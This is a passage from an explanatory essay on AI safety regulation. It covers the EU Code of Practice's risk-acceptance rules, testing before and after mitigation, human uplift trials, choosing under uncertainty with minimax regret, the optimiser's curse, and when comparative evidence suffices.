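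AI safety has nothing like the pooled trials of blood pressure drugs. A developer could start with common, less serious harms, such as scams that victims report, and check whether the mitigations that do best on its tests also reduce those reports most. But test results that predict a mitigation's effect on scams may not predict its effect on biological weapons, just as a drug's effect on blood pressure predicts its effect on strokes but not on heart failure.

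### Rules that ask whether the remaining risk is acceptable

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. They can meet these duties by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties apply to new models from 2 August 2025, and the Commission can enforce them from a year later.

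Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a developer has to estimate the probability and severity of each serious risk from its model and set criteria in advance for what counts as acceptable. It may release the model only if the risks meet those criteria with a safety margin. Otherwise, it has to add mitigations or restrict the release, then assess the risks again. Before release, it also has to send the EU's AI Office a detailed justification, including the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

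A ranking of mitigations doesn't show whether a risk is acceptable. Suppose a model would cause 20 serious incidents a year without mitigations, 8 with a filter and 11 with a fine-tune, and the developer has set the limit at 5. The developer can correctly rank the filter first, but it still can't release the model with either mitigation because both leave the risk above the limit.

The Code doesn't require precise numbers. An estimate can be a word such as "moderate" or "critical", so the developer mainly has to show which side of a threshold the risk falls on. But the safety margin has to allow for errors in the assessment and for people getting around the mitigations. If the developer estimates 3 incidents a year and could be wrong by a factor of two, the true number could be 6, which is over the limit. A developer with poor estimates therefore needs either a much safer model or better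 measurements.

Developers' frameworks have a similar structure. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, offers developers a template based mainly on the Code, with separate sections on risk acceptance and on how effective the mitigations are.

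### Testing before and after mitigation

In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should test models both before and after adding safety measures, and publish both sets of results. Tests before mitigation show what a model could do if someone stole it, retrained it or found a new jailbreak, while tests afterward show whether the safety measures work. At the time, most developers reported only one of the two.

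Suppose model X gives dangerous help in 60 of 100 attempts without mitigations and 6 with them, while model Y does so in 10 and 5. If the mitigations fail, X is six times as dangerous as Y, but someone who sees only the results with mitigations would think the models about equally safe. Someone who ranks the mitigations by their effect would put X's far ahead, although Y is less risky both with and without them.

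Bowen and colleagues illustrated their argument with four models that are now old. They had no access to versions without safety measures, so they used a test of chemistry knowledge as a substitute. They then rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests:

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | under 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
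| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | under 15% |

With limits of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, GPT-4o fails both. The model o1 passes on compliance but not on knowledge, so OpenAI would have to guard it against theft more carefully than Google would have to guard Gemini. Bowen and colleagues chose these limits arbitrarily, and both measures are surrogates, so the table illustrates the method but doesn't establish which models are safe.

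The Code already requires part of this. Developers must give the AI Office a comparison of a model's risks with mitigations in place and its risks when testers have drawn out its full capabilities. The public may see much less, because developers publish only summaries, and only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and can remove details that would help attackers. Bowen and colleagues suggest that developers should at least disclose whether a model exceeds preset limits for dangerous capability, and that government institutes should be able to test it without its safety measures.

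### What human uplift studies add

Human uplift studies test how much access to a model helps people. They measure something closer to real harm than tests of the model's own knowledge do, and they estimate the size of an effect. The Code lists them among its examples of evaluation methods.

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running these studies. The experts discussed 16 studies, 15 of them randomised. The studies had from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. Suppose a study splits 110 people evenly into groups with and without AI, and 20% succeed with it and 10% without. The estimated uplift is 10 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 23. A regulator could hardly decide from this whether the risk is acceptable.

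Larger studies would narrow the interval, but the experts also described problems that more participants wouldn't solve:

- Researchers can't recruit real attackers, so students or professionals take their place.
- A study can cover only a few of the ways to cause harm. If AI doesn't help with those, it may still help with others.
- Developers update models during a study. One expert noticed that what was supposedly the same model had begun to refuse far more often.
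- People in the group without AI may use it anyway, and ordinary software increasingly includes it.
- Participants know whether they have AI, so their expectations can affect how they perform.
- People get better at using AI, so a result can be out of date within months, and repeating a study means recruiting new people.

Some of these problems matter less for a ranking. If a fifth of the people in the group without AI secretly use it, an uplift of 10 points will look like 8. But if the study also has one group that uses the model with a filter and another that uses a fine-tuned version, the developer can rank the filter and the fine-tune by comparing those two groups directly. The developer still needs the group without AI to measure how much uplift remains, which determines whether the risk is acceptable.

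The experts suggested several remedies. Developers could guarantee researchers access to a fixed version of a model. Researchers could lend participants laptops that block AI sites, or let them admit to cheating without a penalty so that analysts can exclude their data. Developers often release products in stages, so they could work with researchers to compare people who get access early with similar people who get it late.

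### Choosing between ranges

Even good studies may only narrow an effect to a range. The economist Charles Manski has studied how to choose treatments in this situation. Suppose mitigation A prevents 2 to 10 serious incidents a year, mitigation B prevents 4 to 6, and the developer doesn't know how likely each value within those ranges is.

One rule is to choose the option with the best worst case. Another, minimax regret, is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest:

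| Choice | Worst case | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| B | 4 | 10 − 4 = 6 |

B has the best worst case, but A is the minimax regret choice, because the developer could lose at most 4 by choosing A instead of B and as much as 6 by choosing B instead of A.

A developer that must install one of the two and wants to avoid a large mistake in either direction has good reason to pick A. But if a regulator requires a mitigation to prevent at least 3 incidents, only B is certain to qualify. The Code's safety margin pushes developers towards B for the same reason.

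Manski also showed that splitting a population between treatments can be better than choosing one. If the developer gives A to 60% of users and B to 40%, the largest possible regret falls to 2.4. If it assigns users at random, it also learns which mitigation works better. But this assumes that people stay in their group. Attackers who can open several accounts will look for one with the weaker mitigation and use it.

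Under minimax regret, adding an option can change the developer's choice between the existing ones, even if it doesn't choose the new one. Suppose the developer adds a mitigation C, which prevents between 0 and 12 incidents. The largest possible regret is now 10 for A, 8 for B and 10 for C, so the developer switches from A to B. If it chose the option with the best worst case instead, it would pick B with or without C.

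Ranges can also overlap when the developer knows which intervention is better. Suppose A prevents 2 to 10 incidents and D prevents 1 to 9, depending on a shared unknown such as the number of attackers, and A always prevents one more than D. The ranges overlap almost completely, although A is better in every case. As with the review policies for AI agents, the developer should estimate the difference directly.

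### The optimiser's curse

The largest of many noisy estimates is usually too high, as with the estimated effect of reviewing an AI agent's timestamp tool. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimiser's curse in 2006.

If ten mitigations are equally good and the noise in each estimate has a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is too high by about 1.5 on average. The figure is about 0.6 with two mitigations and about 2.5 with 100. Developers have many options to test. Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, collected 831 mitigations from 13 published frameworks, though many are management practices.

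Suppose each of ten filters prevents 20 harmful answers per 100 requests, and each estimate has a standard error of 3. The filter with the highest estimate will appear to prevent about 24.6 on average. The developer loses nothing by choosing it, since the filters are equally good. But if company policy requires a filter to prevent at least 23, there is an 82% chance that at least one will appear to qualify, although none does. If the developer tested only one filter, the chance would be 16%.

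The curse can also change the order when some estimates are noisier than others, as with the agent's rarely used tools. Smith and Winkler's remedy is again to pull each estimate towards what the developer would have expected beforehand. If the true effect has a standard deviation of τ across filters and an estimate has a standard error of σ, the corrected value is

average + (estimate − average) × τ² / (τ² + σ²).

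Suppose filters prevent 20 harmful answers on average, with τ = 3. Filter A's estimate is 27, with a standard error of 6, and filter B's is 25, with a standard error of 2. The corrected values are 21.4 for A and 23.5 for B, so the developer should choose B.

A simpler remedy is to test the winner again on new data and report only the new result. This removes the bias that came from picking the highest score. It doesn't remove errors that both tests share, such as those from a judge that misses half of all harmful answers. And if the developer retests five filters and reports the best of the new results, the winner's curse returns. A regulator could prevent that by asking the developer to name the filter before the second test begins.

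### Whether to accept comparative evidence

Regulators have to decide what evidence to accept while estimates of absolute risk remain poor. Supporters of comparative evidence can point out that if regulators require measurements nobody can make, developers will either be unable to release anything or make up numbers. Comparisons are often more reliable because shared errors cancel, and they can already help developers choose better mitigations.

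The European Commission's Code accepts comparisons for some purposes. A developer has lighter duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For example, the developer doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to the model for monitoring after release. But it has to justify both the comparison and the claim that the reference model is safe. If the reference model's risk is acceptable and the new model's is no higher, the new model's risk is acceptable too, even if its exact size is unknown.

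The arrhythmia trial is a strong argument against relying on a ranking alone. If the investigators had compared encainide only with flecainide, they might have found the better of the two and never learned that patients did better without either drug. Similarly, the safer of two AI models may still be too dangerous to release.

The reference can also get worse over time. If a developer compares each model with the one before, and its tests can't detect a 10% increase in risk, the fifth new model could be 61% riskier than the original. Comparing every model with the original would avoid this. Comparisons with competitors raise a similar problem. OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first check that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe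 harm. But if every developer reasoned this way, one careless release could lower the standard for all of them.

How useful a comparison is depends on the decision. A regulator has little reason to wait for an absolute estimate when a developer is choosing between two filters for a model already in use, or making a small update to a model that has passed a full assessment. The case for relying on a comparison alone is much weaker when a model has a new dangerous capability, because no earlier model can serve as a safe reference.

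Regulators could also accept weaker evidence for a limited time. The FDA does this through accelerated approval, which allows some drugs onto the market based on their effect on a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. Fleming and Powers describe the problems that followed when the FDA approved natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug, because it reduced relapses in short trials. Doctors then discovered that it could cause an often fatal brain infection, and they struggled to judge whether the drug was worth that risk because nobody had established whether it prevented lasting disability. An AI regulator that accepts a comparison for now could avoid some of this difficulty by setting a deadline for measuring the remaining risk and deciding in advance what happens if the developer misses it.
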